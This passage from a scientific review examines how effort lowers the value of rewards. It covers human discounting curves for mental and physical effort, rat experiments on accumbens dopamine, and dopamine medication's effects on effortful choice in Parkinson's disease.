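If 150 squeezes subtracted a fixed 32 złoty from every reward, the amount effect would be much stronger, and a reward of 3,000 złoty would lose only about 1% of its value. A multiplicative curve with one fixed constant would produce no amount effect and would reduce the largest reward by 40%, or nearly 1,200 złoty. The actual losses lie between these predictions, as they did in the handgrip experiments.

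However, the table measures losses in money, and an extra złoty may be worth less to someone who is already getting 3,000 than to someone getting 80. If the value of money grows with its square root, 80 złoty has a value of 8.94 and 48 złoty a value of 6.93, so the squeezes reduce the value by about 2 units. Subtracting the same 2 units from the larger rewards gives losses of about 76 złoty on 400 and 215 złoty on 3,000, not far from the actual 74 and 273. Losses that grow with the reward are therefore compatible with a purely additive cost. To explain the losses for the sums in this way, the value of each extra złoty would have to fall even faster than the square root implies.

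Even with the same curvature, the multiplicative model predicts no amount effect. If effort halves the value of 80 złoty, from 8.94 to 4.47, the offer is worth the same as 20 złoty. If it halves the value of 400 złoty, from 20 to 10, the offer is worth the same as 100 złoty. In both cases, the money equivalent is a quarter of the original amount.

Some independent evidence supports treating money and effort differently. In *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, participants valued the energy they spent on arm movements objectively, without the diminishing sensitivity that people show to reward. This suggests that effort cost rises roughly in a straight line with energy spent, which is a different shape from the curves already described.

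A curved relation between money and its subjective value cannot explain all the questionnaire results. The exponent of the group's curve for squeezing rose from 1.01 at the smallest reward to 3.31 at the largest. A model with parabolic cost and square-root value predicts a rise only from about 1.9 to 2.0. Neither simple model explains such a large change, though using medians may have inflated it.

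Evidence from smaller rewards that people might actually receive is mixed. Escobar and Mitchell report that one team found the amount effect for mental effort with rewards of €2 and €5, while another found none for grip force with €1 and €5, either in people with schizophrenia or in healthy participants. If effort lowered every reward by the same fixed amount, the grip-force study should have found a large effect, since subtracting 50 cents removes half of €1 but only a tenth of €5. The amount effect also appears in delay discounting, so part of it may come from how people treat small sums in general.

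### Holding letters in memory

In the N-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the person indicates whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The 1-back requires comparing each letter with the one just before it, while the 4-back requires remembering the last four letters in order and updating them every few seconds. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) used this task because they could raise the memory load without making the work longer. Every run had 64 letters at the same pace.

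Their first experiment included 25 younger adults (average age 22) and 25 older adults (average age 75). The younger group practised up to the 6-back and the older group up to the 4-back. The researchers identified each level by a colour so that its number would not influence the price people put on it. Participants then chose between $2 for repeating a harder level and a smaller sum for repeating the 1-back. The smaller sum began at $1. After the first choice, it rose by 50 cents if the person chose the harder level and fell by 50 cents if they chose the 1-back. Each later adjustment was half the size of the one before, so the sixth and last was about 1.5 cents. At the end, the computer picked one choice at random, and the person did that task four more times for pay. The pay depended on keeping up the effort, not on accuracy, so people had less reason to avoid hard levels just because they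 made mistakes.

The $2 offer for the 4-back was worth 98 cents to the younger adults and 40 cents to the older ones. These figures compare the 4-back with the 1-back, which also takes some effort, so the loss of value would be greater if the 4-back were compared with no effort. The researchers summarised each person's curve by the area under it, where 1 means no loss of value. The area averaged 0.72 for younger adults and 0.36 for older adults, but individuals ranged from 0.015, for someone who always took the easier task, to 1.0, for someone who always took the harder one.

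Older adults also performed worse, which might have explained their reluctance, so Westbrook and colleagues fitted a statistical model that held accuracy and response speed constant. Older adults still placed a lower value on the harder levels, and that value still fell faster as the load increased. *Aging and Economic Preferences*, a meta-analysis, found no significant effect of age on effort preferences overall. It found some evidence of an age effect specific to mental effort, but from few studies.

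On average, value fell in a roughly straight line as N increased. Westbrook and colleagues tested for a linear trend but did not compare discount equations, so their result does not rule out a slight curve. The straight line also depends on using N as the measure of effort. The younger adults rated the effort of each level on a scale from 0 to 21, and their average ratings from the 1-back to the 6-back were 6.7, 11.1, 14.3, 15.5, 15.7 and 15.6. Felt effort hardly changed beyond the 4-back, but value kept falling. Plotted against felt effort instead of N, value would fall at a sharply increasing rate.

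The ratings may have levelled off because people were already near the top of the scale. People may also have avoided the hardest levels partly because they disliked failing, which they felt they did more as N increased. The shape of a mental-effort curve means little unless there is reason to think the steps along its effort axis are equal.

### Switching attention and squeezing a handle

*Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs* compared mental and physical effort in the same 34 people. In the mental task, participants watched a rapid stream of characters on one side of the screen and looked for a 7. When a 3 appeared in the centre, they had to switch to the stream on the other side. The easiest level required one switch and the hardest required six. In the physical task, they held a grip at one of six forces, from 8% to 33% of their maximum voluntary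 contraction (MVC). Every trial in both tasks lasted 14 seconds.

After 60 practice trials of each task, participants lay in a brain scanner and chose between the easiest level for one credit and a harder level for two to ten credits. They did no work in the scanner, but afterwards they had to carry out ten of their choices, picked at random. On average, participants accepted hard offers about equally often in the two tasks, and acceptance fell with effort in the same way in both.

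The researchers then fitted 36 models to individual choices, using linear, hyperbolic, parabolic and exponential discounting curves. Some models assumed that a person had the same discounting constant or the same choice noise in both tasks, and others estimated these separately. The model that ranked best on both information criteria used a hyperbolic curve for switching attention and a parabolic curve for gripping, with a separate discounting constant for each.

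The physical result agrees with the earlier handgrip experiments, even though the forces were light. The parabolic curve fit better than the linear one, which again suggests that value falls faster as effort rises. The mental result is harder to interpret, because the hyperbolic curve may have fit best because of its bend or because of its multiplicative form. Mental effort might remove a share of the reward's value at a steady rate, as in SV = A(1 − lE), which none of the four curves describes. But the hyperbolic curve also fit better than the exponential, which removes a share too but flattens out less. This gives some support to the idea that value falls more slowly as mental effort rises.

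The number of switches is no better than N as a unit of effort. If going from one switch to two feels like a bigger step than going from five to six, the discounting curve will seem to flatten when plotted against switches. Escobar and Mitchell likewise suggest that the different curves may reflect the levels of effort in the two tasks rather than a difference in kind.

The questionnaire data from Białaszek and colleagues suggest the opposite. At the group level, the corrected Akaike criterion favoured the exponential curve for squeezes, though the power and hyperbolic curves fit almost as well, and the parabolic curve for sums. A reward would then lose value more and more slowly as physical effort increased, but faster and faster as mental effort did. The studies also varied physical effort differently, one by the force of a single grip and the other by the number of squeezes. Whether people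 have to work harder or just do more may affect the curve as much as whether the work is physical or mental.

The two studies also differ on whether people who dislike one kind of effort dislike the other. On the questionnaire, people's l for squeezes correlated with their l for sums at between 0.43 and 0.53 when the reward was the same. But in the power equation used to estimate l, a change in l can offset a change in s. For squeezes at 80 złoty, the correlation between l and s was −0.95, so l alone is a poor measure of how much someone minds the work. Using one questionnaire for both tasks may also have raised the correlation between tasks, because people tend to answer similar pages in similar ways.

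In the scanner experiment, the correlation between the two discounting constants was 0.22 and not statistically significant. But with only 34 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.5, which includes most of the questionnaire's range. Discounting may be no more similar between two mental tasks than between a mental and a physical one. In an experiment that Escobar and Mitchell describe, the correspondence between discounting for the N-back and for understanding speech in noise was only 0.31.

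### What the scanner showed

The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The researchers calculated the subjective value of every offer from each person's fitted curves, then looked for brain areas where the signal varied with that value. According to *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs*, it did so in largely the same areas for both kinds of effort. These included the dorsomedial and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (in the upper part of the frontal lobes), the intraparietal sulcus (a groove towards the back of the brain) and the anterior insula (beneath the side of the frontal lobe). In these areas the signal rose with effort and fell with reward, so it was strongest for the least attractive offers.

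Activity in the right amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, varied with the reward's value only when the effort was mental. This fits earlier experiments in rodents, in which switching off the amygdala affected choices about mental effort differently from choices about physical effort.

Shared brain areas are compatible with different discount curves, because the same region could compare rewards with costs that other regions compute in different ways. The overlap also does not mean that the same neurons respond to both kinds of effort, since each point in a scan averages over many cells. Some of the signal might also reflect how hard the decision was. Response times did not vary with effort or reward, which counts against this, but they were measured only from when the response prompt appeared. By then people had already seen the offer and may have decided.

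### Curves that rise

The curves discussed so far all assume that more effort never makes a reward more valuable. In *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value* (2025), Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman tested this assumption with 91 people, a mug worth 15 złoty and five climbs of 45 to 270 stairs. Some participants chose between cash and a mug they would have to climb for. The others imagined or heard that they had already climbed for the mug, and chose between keeping it and giving it up for cash. The computer adjusted the cash to find the indifference point for each climb.

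Every participant made hypothetical choices in a first session. Two to three weeks later, some repeated them and others did a "real" version, which began with 270 steps on a stair machine and ended with participants receiving either the mug or the money from one of their choices. Everyone in the real version climbed the same number of steps, so people deciding whether to keep a mug they had supposedly earned with 45 steps had actually climbed 270. The real condition therefore tested experience of the work and a tangible reward, without requiring people to do the work they accepted.

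| | Effect of effort, hypothetical | Effect of effort, real |
|---|---|---|
| Climb still to come | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Climb already done | −0.06 | +0.10 |

The numbers are slopes from a logistic model, where a negative slope means people chose the mug less often as the number of stairs increased. When the climb was still to come, more stairs made the mug less attractive in both versions, though less so for people who had tried the stair machine. The only positive slope was for real mugs that people had supposedly already earned, and its 95% confidence interval (0.01 to 0.19) barely excludes zero. Escobar and Mitchell found only one study that directly compared real and hypothetical choices. People in the real condition might actually have to climb the stairs of a tall building, but discounting did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

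To describe individuals, Marcowski and colleagues combined a positive and a negative effect of effort in one equation:

SV = A × [1 + ωδ₁E^γ₁ − (1 − ω)δ₂E^γ₂]

The first term after the 1 adds value and the second removes it. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ set the size of the two effects, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the shape of each one's curve. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. When ω is 0, the term that adds value drops out, and the equation becomes a power curve in which effort removes a share of the reward.

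With both terms included, the reward's value can change direction as effort increases. In one of the researchers' illustrations, the gain is 2E^1.5 and the loss is 1.5E³. The reward is worth 1.52 times its original value at half of maximum effort, peaks at 1.67 times at about three quarters, and drops to 1.5 times at maximum effort. The gain grows faster at first, but the loss grows faster at high effort because it has the larger exponent.

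Marcowski and colleagues sorted the fitted curves by shape:

| | Falling throughout | Rising throughout | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb still to come | 41% | 8% | 51% |
| Climb already done | 25% | 16% | 59% |

Mixed curves rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If half of all people really had such curves before starting work, neither the hyperbolic nor the parabolic equation could describe them. However, the researchers' own equation uses five constants to describe how value changes over five climbs, so a few inconsistent choices can turn a falling curve into a mixed one. The researchers simulated choices from this equation and recovered similar constants, but this does not show how often the method would produce a mixed curve for someone whose true curve only falls.

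When the climb was still to come, the two-part equation correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, compared with 67.4% for the ordinary power curve. But the held-back choices came from the same five blocks as the rest, so a run of careless answers about one climb would affect both sets. The equation was also the best predictor in only about a third of individual cases.

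Value rose most clearly when the climb was already over. Giving up the mug then would not have saved any steps, so those choices do not show how effort that a person can still avoid affects the value of a reward. When the effort was still to come, only 8% of the fitted curves rose throughout.

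## Rats at the barrier: what dopamine loss changes

Experiments on rats can help distinguish a loss of interest in the reward from a greater dislike of the work, because researchers can disable one chemical system in the brain and see which choices change. Most of this research concerns dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain. Researchers agree that rats with too little dopamine there choose easier options, but they disagree about why.

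### The barrier maze

Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018) review these experiments, many from their own laboratory, in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*. Their standard test uses a T-shaped maze. One arm holds four food pellets and the other holds two, and an upright barrier blocks the way to the four. *Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats* describes a recent version with arms 60 cm long and a barrier that is raised from 10 cm to 20 and then 30 cm during training.

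Healthy rats usually climb the barrier. After experimenters inject 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons, into the accumbens, the rats mostly choose the two free pellets instead. *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats* reports that every rat chose the larger, harder reward on more than 75% of trials before surgery. Just after surgery, four groups with damage to the dopamine system or the frontal cortex chose it on fewer than 20% of trials on average, while rats that had sham surgery still chose it on more than half. The 20% figure combines different kinds of damage, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of losing dopamine.

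Drugs that block dopamine receptors produce the same shift without destroying any neurons. Blocking either of the two receptor families, D1 or D2, is enough.

Salamone and colleagues report three checks on whether a rat that avoids the barrier has forgotten which arm holds more food or is too weak to climb. Without a barrier, dopamine-depleted rats still choose four pellets over two. With a barrier in both arms, mice given the D2 blocker haloperidol still choose the larger reward. When the four pellets are behind a barrier and the other arm is empty, dopamine-depleted rats still climb and eat.

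The depleted rats also differed from normal rats in other ways. According to *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices*, they were initially slower to set off in every version of the maze it covers, including the one with no barrier. Their preference for the four pellets also weakened slightly and temporarily when the other arm was empty.

### Working for pellets or eating chow

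In the other common test, a rat can press a lever five times for a pellet it likes or eat freely available ordinary laboratory chow. Healthy rats get most of their food by pressing. Salamone and colleagues found that rats press much less and eat much more chow after dopamine depletion or low doses of a dopamine blocker.

The increase in chow intake varies between experiments. In *Comparison of acute treatment with delayed-onset versus rapid-acting antidepressants on effort-related choice*, haloperidol at 0.01 to 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight reduced pressing but left chow intake unchanged. This makes a general slowing of movement a more plausible explanation for the reduced pressing. It doesn't make loss of appetite more plausible, because a less hungry rat should also have eaten less chow.

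Salamone and colleagues also tested appetite directly. Feeding rats beforehand reduced both pressing and chow intake, and several appetite-suppressing drugs cut pressing without increasing chow intake. When both foods were free, low doses of dopamine blockers did not change how much the rats ate or which food they preferred.

Tetrabenazine also lowers dopamine, by stopping neurons from packing it into the small sacs that release it. Doctors prescribe the drug for Huntington's disease, and it can cause depression and fatigue. It makes rats press less and eat more chow. It also shifts them from working for strong sugar water to drinking weaker sugar water for free, at doses that don't change which solution they prefer or how they react to the taste.

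Tetrabenazine depletes noradrenaline and serotonin as well as dopamine, so researchers cannot tell from its effect alone which of the three matters. They therefore tried to undo the effect with other drugs, mostly reuptake blockers, which stop neurons from taking a released chemical back in and so leave more of it outside the cells.

| Second drug | Main action | Reverses the shift to easy food? |
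|---|---|---|
| GBR12909, methylphenidate, modafinil, lisdexamfetamine | Raise dopamine, some of them also noradrenaline | Yes |
| Bupropion | Blocks reuptake of dopamine and noradrenaline | Yes |
| MSX-3 | Blocks adenosine A2A receptors, which oppose dopamine's effects | Yes |
| Desipramine | Blocks reuptake of noradrenaline | No |
| Fluoxetine, citalopram | Block reuptake of serotonin | No |

The results in the table come from Salamone and colleagues, except those for MSX-3, which Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues (2026) review in *Neurochemical drivers of effort*. The pattern suggests that dopamine is involved, although the reversal is not always complete. In *The Novel Atypical Dopamine Uptake Inhibitor (S)-CE-123 Partially Reverses the Effort-Related Effects*, eight rats received 1 mg/kg of tetrabenazine, and adding 24 mg/kg of a newer dopamine reuptake blocker restored only part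 of their pressing.

Extra dopamine can also make otherwise untreated rats work more. In a progressive-ratio test, each pellet requires more presses than the last, until the rat gives up and turns to the chow. Salamone and colleagues report that bupropion and several dopamine reuptake blockers increased pressing, while fluoxetine and the noradrenaline drugs desipramine and atomoxetine did not.

### Two accounts of the same choices

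Salamone and colleagues conclude that dopamine in the accumbens spurs animals to exert effort. On their account, less dopamine biases an animal towards easy options and more dopamine towards hard ones, without changing how much it values food. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* summarises their view as being that dopamine energises behaviour and reduces the influence of required work on choice.

Walton and Bouret (2019), in *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?*, argue that dopamine mainly signals the reward an animal can expect. In their view, a rise in dopamine encourages the animal to start acting, more strongly when the expected reward is larger. They accept that dopamine leads animals to spend energy, but argue that this effect depends on the size of the reward, not the amount of work.

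Both accounts predict the results in the maze. Suppose a rat values each option at rA − cE, where A is the number of pellets and E is 1 if there is a barrier and 0 otherwise. In a healthy rat, r (sensitivity to reward) and c (sensitivity to effort) are both 1. Dopamine loss could lower r to 0.4, so that food counts for less, or raise c to 2.5, so that climbing counts for more. The table gives the value of the larger reward minus the value of the smaller one, so the rat prefers the larger reward when the number is positive.

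| Choice | Healthy | Food counts for less | Climbing counts for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four behind a barrier, two free | 1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Four free, two free | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Four behind a barrier, two behind a barrier | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Four behind a barrier, nothing in the other arm | 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Either change makes the rat avoid the barrier in the first choice and leaves its preference intact in the other three. The controls therefore show that the rat can still climb and still prefers more food to less, but food may have become somewhat less attractive to it.

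Every number in the third column is 0.4 times the one beside it in the fourth, so the two changes differ only in how consistently the rat should choose. If food counted for less, the rat should make more mistakes when there is no barrier, but this could be hard to detect. With a choice-rule slope of 5, for example, the rat would still take the four pellets on 98% of trials. The progressive-ratio test has the same limitation because, as *Putting desire on a budget* points out, an animal may work longer either because the benefit seems larger or because the cost seems smaller.

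The accounts differ in other predictions. If dopamine signals expected reward, its release should track the size of a coming reward more closely than it tracks the work required, and blocking dopamine should also make animals less willing to wait or concentrate for a larger reward. If dopamine specifically mobilises physical effort, blocking it should have a larger effect as the work gets harder and should not affect choices about other demands, such as waiting or concentrating.

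### Dopamine before the work begins

Gan and colleagues (2010) measured dopamine in the rat accumbens several times a second while cues signaled which lever was available. As Walton and Bouret describe the experiment, one option always required 16 presses for one pellet. In some sessions the alternative gave four pellets for 16 presses, and in others it gave one pellet for two presses. Gan and colleagues chose these alternatives so that the larger reward and the lower effort were about equally attractive.

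Dopamine rose reliably more for the cue that promised four pellets than for the standard option. The cue for easier work had a much weaker effect, which disappeared in rats with ten or more sessions, even though they still strongly preferred the easier option. Doubling the work to 32 presses had no clear effect on dopamine.

Hollon and colleagues (2014) let rats choose between pressing four times for one pellet and pressing more for four pellets. The rats preferred the four pellets when these required eight presses, but switched to the single pellet when the four required 32 or more. Even then, the cue for the four pellets triggered more dopamine release on average than the cue for the single pellet.

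Recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys are consistent with this. Pasquereau and Turner (2013) found that 47% of the neurons responded to the size of the coming reward and only 13% to the effort. But effort rarely affected whether those monkeys worked, so perhaps they did not mind it much. Varazzani and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem with a task in which reward and force influenced the monkeys' willingness to work about equally. The dopamine neurons in these monkeys still responded much more to reward than to effort.

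In another monkey experiment, a cue showed whether one, two, three or four trials remained before the reward. The monkeys worked more readily when fewer trials remained, but the responses of most dopamine neurons did not vary with the cue. Even Walton and Bouret find this slightly puzzling, since more trials also mean a longer wait. They cite other recordings in which dopamine responses shrank as the wait grew.

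The dopamine signal does reflect how much the animal currently wants the reward. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats eat or drink their fill of one reward, then measured dopamine while the rats chose between food and sugar water. Dopamine release fell for the reward they had just had, and when that reward was food, release rose for the sugar water.

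These recordings are strong evidence against the idea that a burst of dopamine represents an offer's net value (reward minus effort). They are weaker evidence against Salamone's account, because animals could need dopamine to work hard even if its release did not vary with the work ahead. The recordings also captured brief bursts at the cue, whereas toxins and drugs alter dopamine for much longer.

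Salamone and colleagues found that rats with depleted accumbens dopamine became more sensitive to the number of presses required, which seems to favour their account. But *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about the Action of Antidepressants* describes a model by Niv and colleagues in which the slowly changing background level of dopamine tracks the average rate of reward. A high average makes time more valuable, so the animal works faster. This model may also explain why dopamine loss barely affects pressing when each reward requires few presses but severely reduces it when each one requires many.

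### Results that each account finds hard

The type of effort matters, which is a difficulty for Salamone's account. Walton and Bouret point out that depleting dopamine in the accumbens makes rats avoid barriers and repeated pressing, but has little effect on choices between actions that require different amounts of force. If the accumbens mobilised physical effort in general, depletion should affect those choices too. They also note that climbing probably takes a negligible amount of energy compared with the rat's other needs, so energy may not be the main reason the barrier deters rats.

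Dopamine blockers also affect waiting, and *Refining the study of decision-making in animals* notes that this complicates lever tasks because extra presses delay the reward. Floresco and colleagues offered rats two pellets for one press or four pellets for up to 20 presses. The dopamine blocker flupenthixol made rats choose the harder option less often, and delay did not account for the change. But according to a table in *Impulsive actions and choices in laboratory animals and humans*, rats in the same experiment became less willing to work at 0.25 mg/kg, and at 0.5 mg/kg they also chose smaller rewards more often to avoid waiting. Willingness to work was therefore more sensitive to the drug than willingness to wait.

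More dopamine does not always make animals less sensitive to work. Salamone and colleagues found that haloperidol and tetrabenazine made rats' demand for food fall more steeply as the number of presses required rose. Minnaard, Luijendijk and colleagues (2022), in *Increased elasticity of sucrose demand during hyperdopaminergic states in rats*, found that unusually high dopamine activity also made demand for sugar fall more steeply, the opposite of what Salamone's account predicts. However, demand can also fall more steeply because animals consume more when few presses are required, so this result does not show that the rats minded the work more.

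A study of monkeys poses a challenge for Walton and Bouret. In *D1- and D2-like receptors differentially mediate the effects of dopaminergic transmission*, Hori, Nagai and colleagues (2021) blocked dopamine receptors and used brain scans to measure how many were blocked. Blocking either receptor family made the monkeys less responsive to the amount of reward and less willing to wait, which fits the expected-reward account. But the researchers, who include Bouret, also report a selective increase in how much workload lowered the value of rewards. The results suggest that dopamine affects the weight of both reward and work.

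Walton and Bouret suggest that noradrenaline may help animals overcome the effort an action requires, since the neurons that release it are highly active around the start of a demanding action. Borderies, Bornert and colleagues tested this in *Pharmacological evidence for the implication of noradrenaline in effort* (2020) by giving monkeys clonidine, which lowers noradrenaline. The monkeys squeezed a grip less hard and gave more weight to the required force when choosing, but their sensitivity to reward did not change. Salamone and colleagues had doubted noradrenaline's importance because drugs that raise it do not make rats work more. The two results are compatible, because too little noradrenaline could impair effort even if extra noradrenaline does not increase it.

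Hosking and colleagues compared physical and mental effort in rats. In the mental task, the rat chose an easy or hard trial, then had to spot a signal in one of five holes. Dopamine blockers made rats less willing to do physical work but not mental work.

The mobilising account is consistent with this result because it concerns physical effort. If blocking dopamine instead lowered the value of food, rats should also have become less willing to concentrate for a larger reward. Walton and Bouret could answer that rats may not mind concentrating very much. If so, c in the earlier equation is small, and r has to fall a long way before the animal changes its choice.

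Periche-Tomas and colleagues argue instead that mental effort may depend more on dopamine in the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, which the experiment did not target directly, and that the rat tasks may not fully capture how animals weigh mental costs against benefits. *Role of Anterior Cingulate Cortex in Instrumental Learning* describes an experiment that blocked D1 receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex itself. The rats responded less but could still learn by watching. This again suggests that dopamine plays a larger role in physical effort than in mental effort, though learning by watching may not require an animal to choose to work hard mentally.

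### Dopamine after the work is done

Effort can also raise dopamine once the work is over. Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami (2019), in *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal*, had monkeys make easy or effortful eye movements. After the effortful movements, dopamine neurons responded more strongly to rewards and to cues that predicted them.

Neir Eshel's team at Stanford found a similar effect in dopamine release in mice. According to Stanford Medicine's *The bigger the bucks, the bigger the (dopamine) bang*, the team varied either how many times a mouse had to poke its nose into a hole or how strong an electric shock it had to endure. Dopamine release increased with larger rewards, and also with more required pokes or stronger shocks. More pokes take longer, which might make the reward more surprising. A stronger shock need not add any delay, so the shock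 results are harder to explain that way.

*Cholinergic modulation of dopamine release drives effortful behavior* (Touponse, Pomrenze and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, traced the source of the extra dopamine. Mice had to make more and more nose pokes for the same amount of sugar while fluorescent sensors tracked dopamine and another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, in the accumbens. *Acetylcholine Helps Dopamine Reward Hard Work* (2026), an account by SFARI, a research funder that supported Eshel, reports that acetylcholine rose with effort and arrived just before the burst of dopamine. It acted on nearby dopamine fibres, making them release more dopamine. When the researchers blocked this signal, the mice became less willing to work as the task got harder but still collected easy rewards.

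This supplies the mechanism that Salamone's account lacked, one inside the accumbens that selectively supports hard work. It also shows that dopamine release at the reward depends on more than how much sugar the animal gets. The result is compatible with that of Gan and colleagues, who measured dopamine at the cue, before the rats had done any work. Upcoming effort may barely lower dopamine at the cue, while effort already made raises it at the reward. The extra dopamine could then encourage the mouse to work again next time. That would be a form of learning about reward, so Walton and Bouret's account could also be right.

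Other recent recordings link dopamine to the start of an action. In *Medial nucleus accumbens dopamine receptors modulate motivation for wheel running*, mice poked their noses into a hole to get access to a running wheel. Dopamine in the accumbens rose before the first poke and again after the tenth. The early rise fits Walton and Bouret's proposal that dopamine helps an animal start acting, but the analysis did not compare different amounts of work.

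Jang and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine and acetylcholine in rats, in a part of the striatum next to the accumbens (reported by Neuroscience News in *Acetylcholine Decides Dopamine's Role*). When dopamine rose during a pause in acetylcholine, it affected learning and later choices. When both rose together, the dopamine rise came just before a movement and predicted how vigorous it would be. If the accumbens works in the same way, measuring dopamine alone cannot show whether a given burst helps the animal learn about reward or helps it move.

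## Dopamine drugs in people: reward weight or effort cost

Researchers can offer a person dozens of combinations of pay and effort in one session, which is hard to do with a rat. So human drug studies can try to estimate reward sensitivity, effort sensitivity, acceptance bias and choice noise separately, and see which a drug changes. This bears on the dispute over whether rats with too little dopamine care less about food or mind the work more. But the results depend on which offers the researchers include and which equation they fit.

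### Why a rise in acceptance is ambiguous

Suppose someone can earn 2 coins for 2 levels of effort, or refuse and get nothing. In the accept-or-refuse equation, their reward sensitivity (r) is 1 per coin, their effort sensitivity (c) is 1.5 per level, and their acceptance bias (b) is zero. Then b + rA − cE = 0 + 2 − 3 = −1, and the person accepts 27% of the time. A drug that doubles r raises the total from −1 to +1 and acceptance to 73%. A drug that lowers c to 0.5 or raises b to 2 has the same effect.

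| How often the person picks | No drug | r rises to 2 | c falls to 0.5 | b rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 coins for 2 levels, over nothing | 27% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 coins for 2 levels, over 2 coins for 2 levels | 73% | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 coins for 3 levels, over 2 coins for 2 levels | 18% | 18% | 38% | 18% |

When two options require the same effort, effort cancels out and only a change in the reward weight, r, affects the choice, while only a change in the effort cost, c, affects it when they pay the same. Larger offers do not help tell these changes apart if pay and effort rise together. For example, acceptance of an offer of 4 coins for 4 levels of effort rises from 12% to 88% whether r doubles or c falls to 0.5.

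In an accept-or-refuse task, researchers get the same information by comparing offers that differ only in reward or only in effort. They have to compare log-odds (the sum b + rA − cE) rather than percentages, because adding 1 to the sum raises acceptance from 50% to 73% but only from 95% to 98%. A drug that shifts the log-odds of every offer equally will therefore seem, in percentages, to act mainly on offers people were undecided about.

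As explained earlier, r equals β and c equals β times l when value follows the linear curve. Doubling r while c stays the same is therefore equivalent to doubling β, which reduces choice noise, and halving l, which reduces effort discounting. If two drugs both changed people's choices in this way, one team could report that its drug increased reward sensitivity, and another that its drug reduced both effort discounting and noise.

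### Parkinson's patients on and off medication

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and the usual medications replace some of the lost dopamine or imitate it. Many patients also become apathetic, so doctors have suspected that a shortage of dopamine causes the apathy. Le Heron, Plant and colleagues tested this idea in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson’s disease* (2018), with 21 apathetic patients, 18 patients without apathy and 32 healthy people of similar age. They tested the patients on two mornings, once after their normal medication and once after none since the night before.

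Each offer was a cartoon tree with 1 to 15 apples, worth a penny each, and a required grip force of 10% to 80% of the person's maximum. The 36 combinations each appeared five times. Refusing an offer took as long as working for it. To limit fatigue, the task switched unpredictably between hands, and a quarter of accepted offers required no squeeze. Participants believed they were earning money for their apples, but the patients all received £10.

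While on medication, apathetic patients had an acceptance rate 15 percentage points lower than healthy people's and 10 points lower than the other patients'. Medication raised acceptance by an average of 6 points across all the patients, though some accepted more offers without it. Apathy and lack of medication both reduced willingness to work, but for different offers. Apathetic patients mainly turned down small rewards, especially when the work was easy, while patients off medication mainly turned down large rewards that required hard work.

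Le Heron and colleagues call the effects distinct for this reason, and because medication helped patients with and without apathy by similar amounts. Medication also made patients squeeze harder than they needed to, by 2.5% of their maximum, while apathy had no such effect. On medication, apathetic patients accepted more high-effort, high-reward offers but kept refusing low-effort, low-reward ones. If apathy were just a more severe lack of dopamine, medication should have made their choices more like those of the other patients. A study of 39 patients could still have missed a modest difference in how the two groups responded to medication.

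It is less clear which parameters changed. Le Heron and colleagues interpret apathy as a weaker response to reward, not a greater dislike of effort. There is good evidence against a greater dislike of effort, since effort influenced the apathetic patients' choices less than the other patients' choices. But a simple drop in r would lower the log-odds most for the largest rewards, producing an interaction between apathy and reward, which they did not find (p = 0.63). A lower acceptance bias fits the refusal of easy offers better, but it would also have reduced acceptance of hard, generous offers, which apathetic patients accepted about as often as the others. It looks more as if the apathetic patients had a minimum reward below which they would not make the effort.

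The medication benefit was greatest for offers that were both hard and generous, which does not match a simple change in r or c either. A higher r should help generous offers at every effort level, and a lower c should help hard offers at every reward level. A multiplicative cost would explain the pattern. Suppose an offer is worth A(1 − lE), and medication lowers l from 0.8 to 0.6. Fifteen apples at 80% of maximum force then gain 2.4 apples in value, while fifteen apples at 10% gain 0.3 and a single apple at 80% gains 0.16. This remains a conjecture, because Le Heron and colleagues analysed their data with a regression instead of a discount curve. The regression gives it some support, since medication significantly changed the effect of effort (p = 0.007) but not that of reward (p = 0.12).

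Patients' maximum force was the same on and off medication, so the medication did not work by making them stronger. They also rated each force level as equally demanding in both conditions. If medication reduced the effort cost, it changed how much the strain counted in the decision, not how strenuous the squeeze felt.

*Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease* had already reported that 26 patients would work harder for a given reward on medication than off it. In that study too, medication did not change maximum force, and the patients whose movement improved most did not show the largest change in willingness. Even on medication, patients were willing to exert less effort than healthy people for the smallest reward.

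Periche-Tomas and colleagues describe a study that links this weak response to small rewards to dopamine. Patients early in the disease, who were untreated or off medication, squeezed less hard than healthy people, particularly when the reward was small. The reduction was largest in those who had lost the most dopamine terminals in the putamen, a part of the striatum that helps control movement. These results are hard to reconcile with Le Heron and colleagues' finding that medication mainly affects large rewards. But the early-stage study measured how hard patients squeezed, not which offers they accepted, and a weak squeeze can reflect a problem with movement as well as a lack of motivation.

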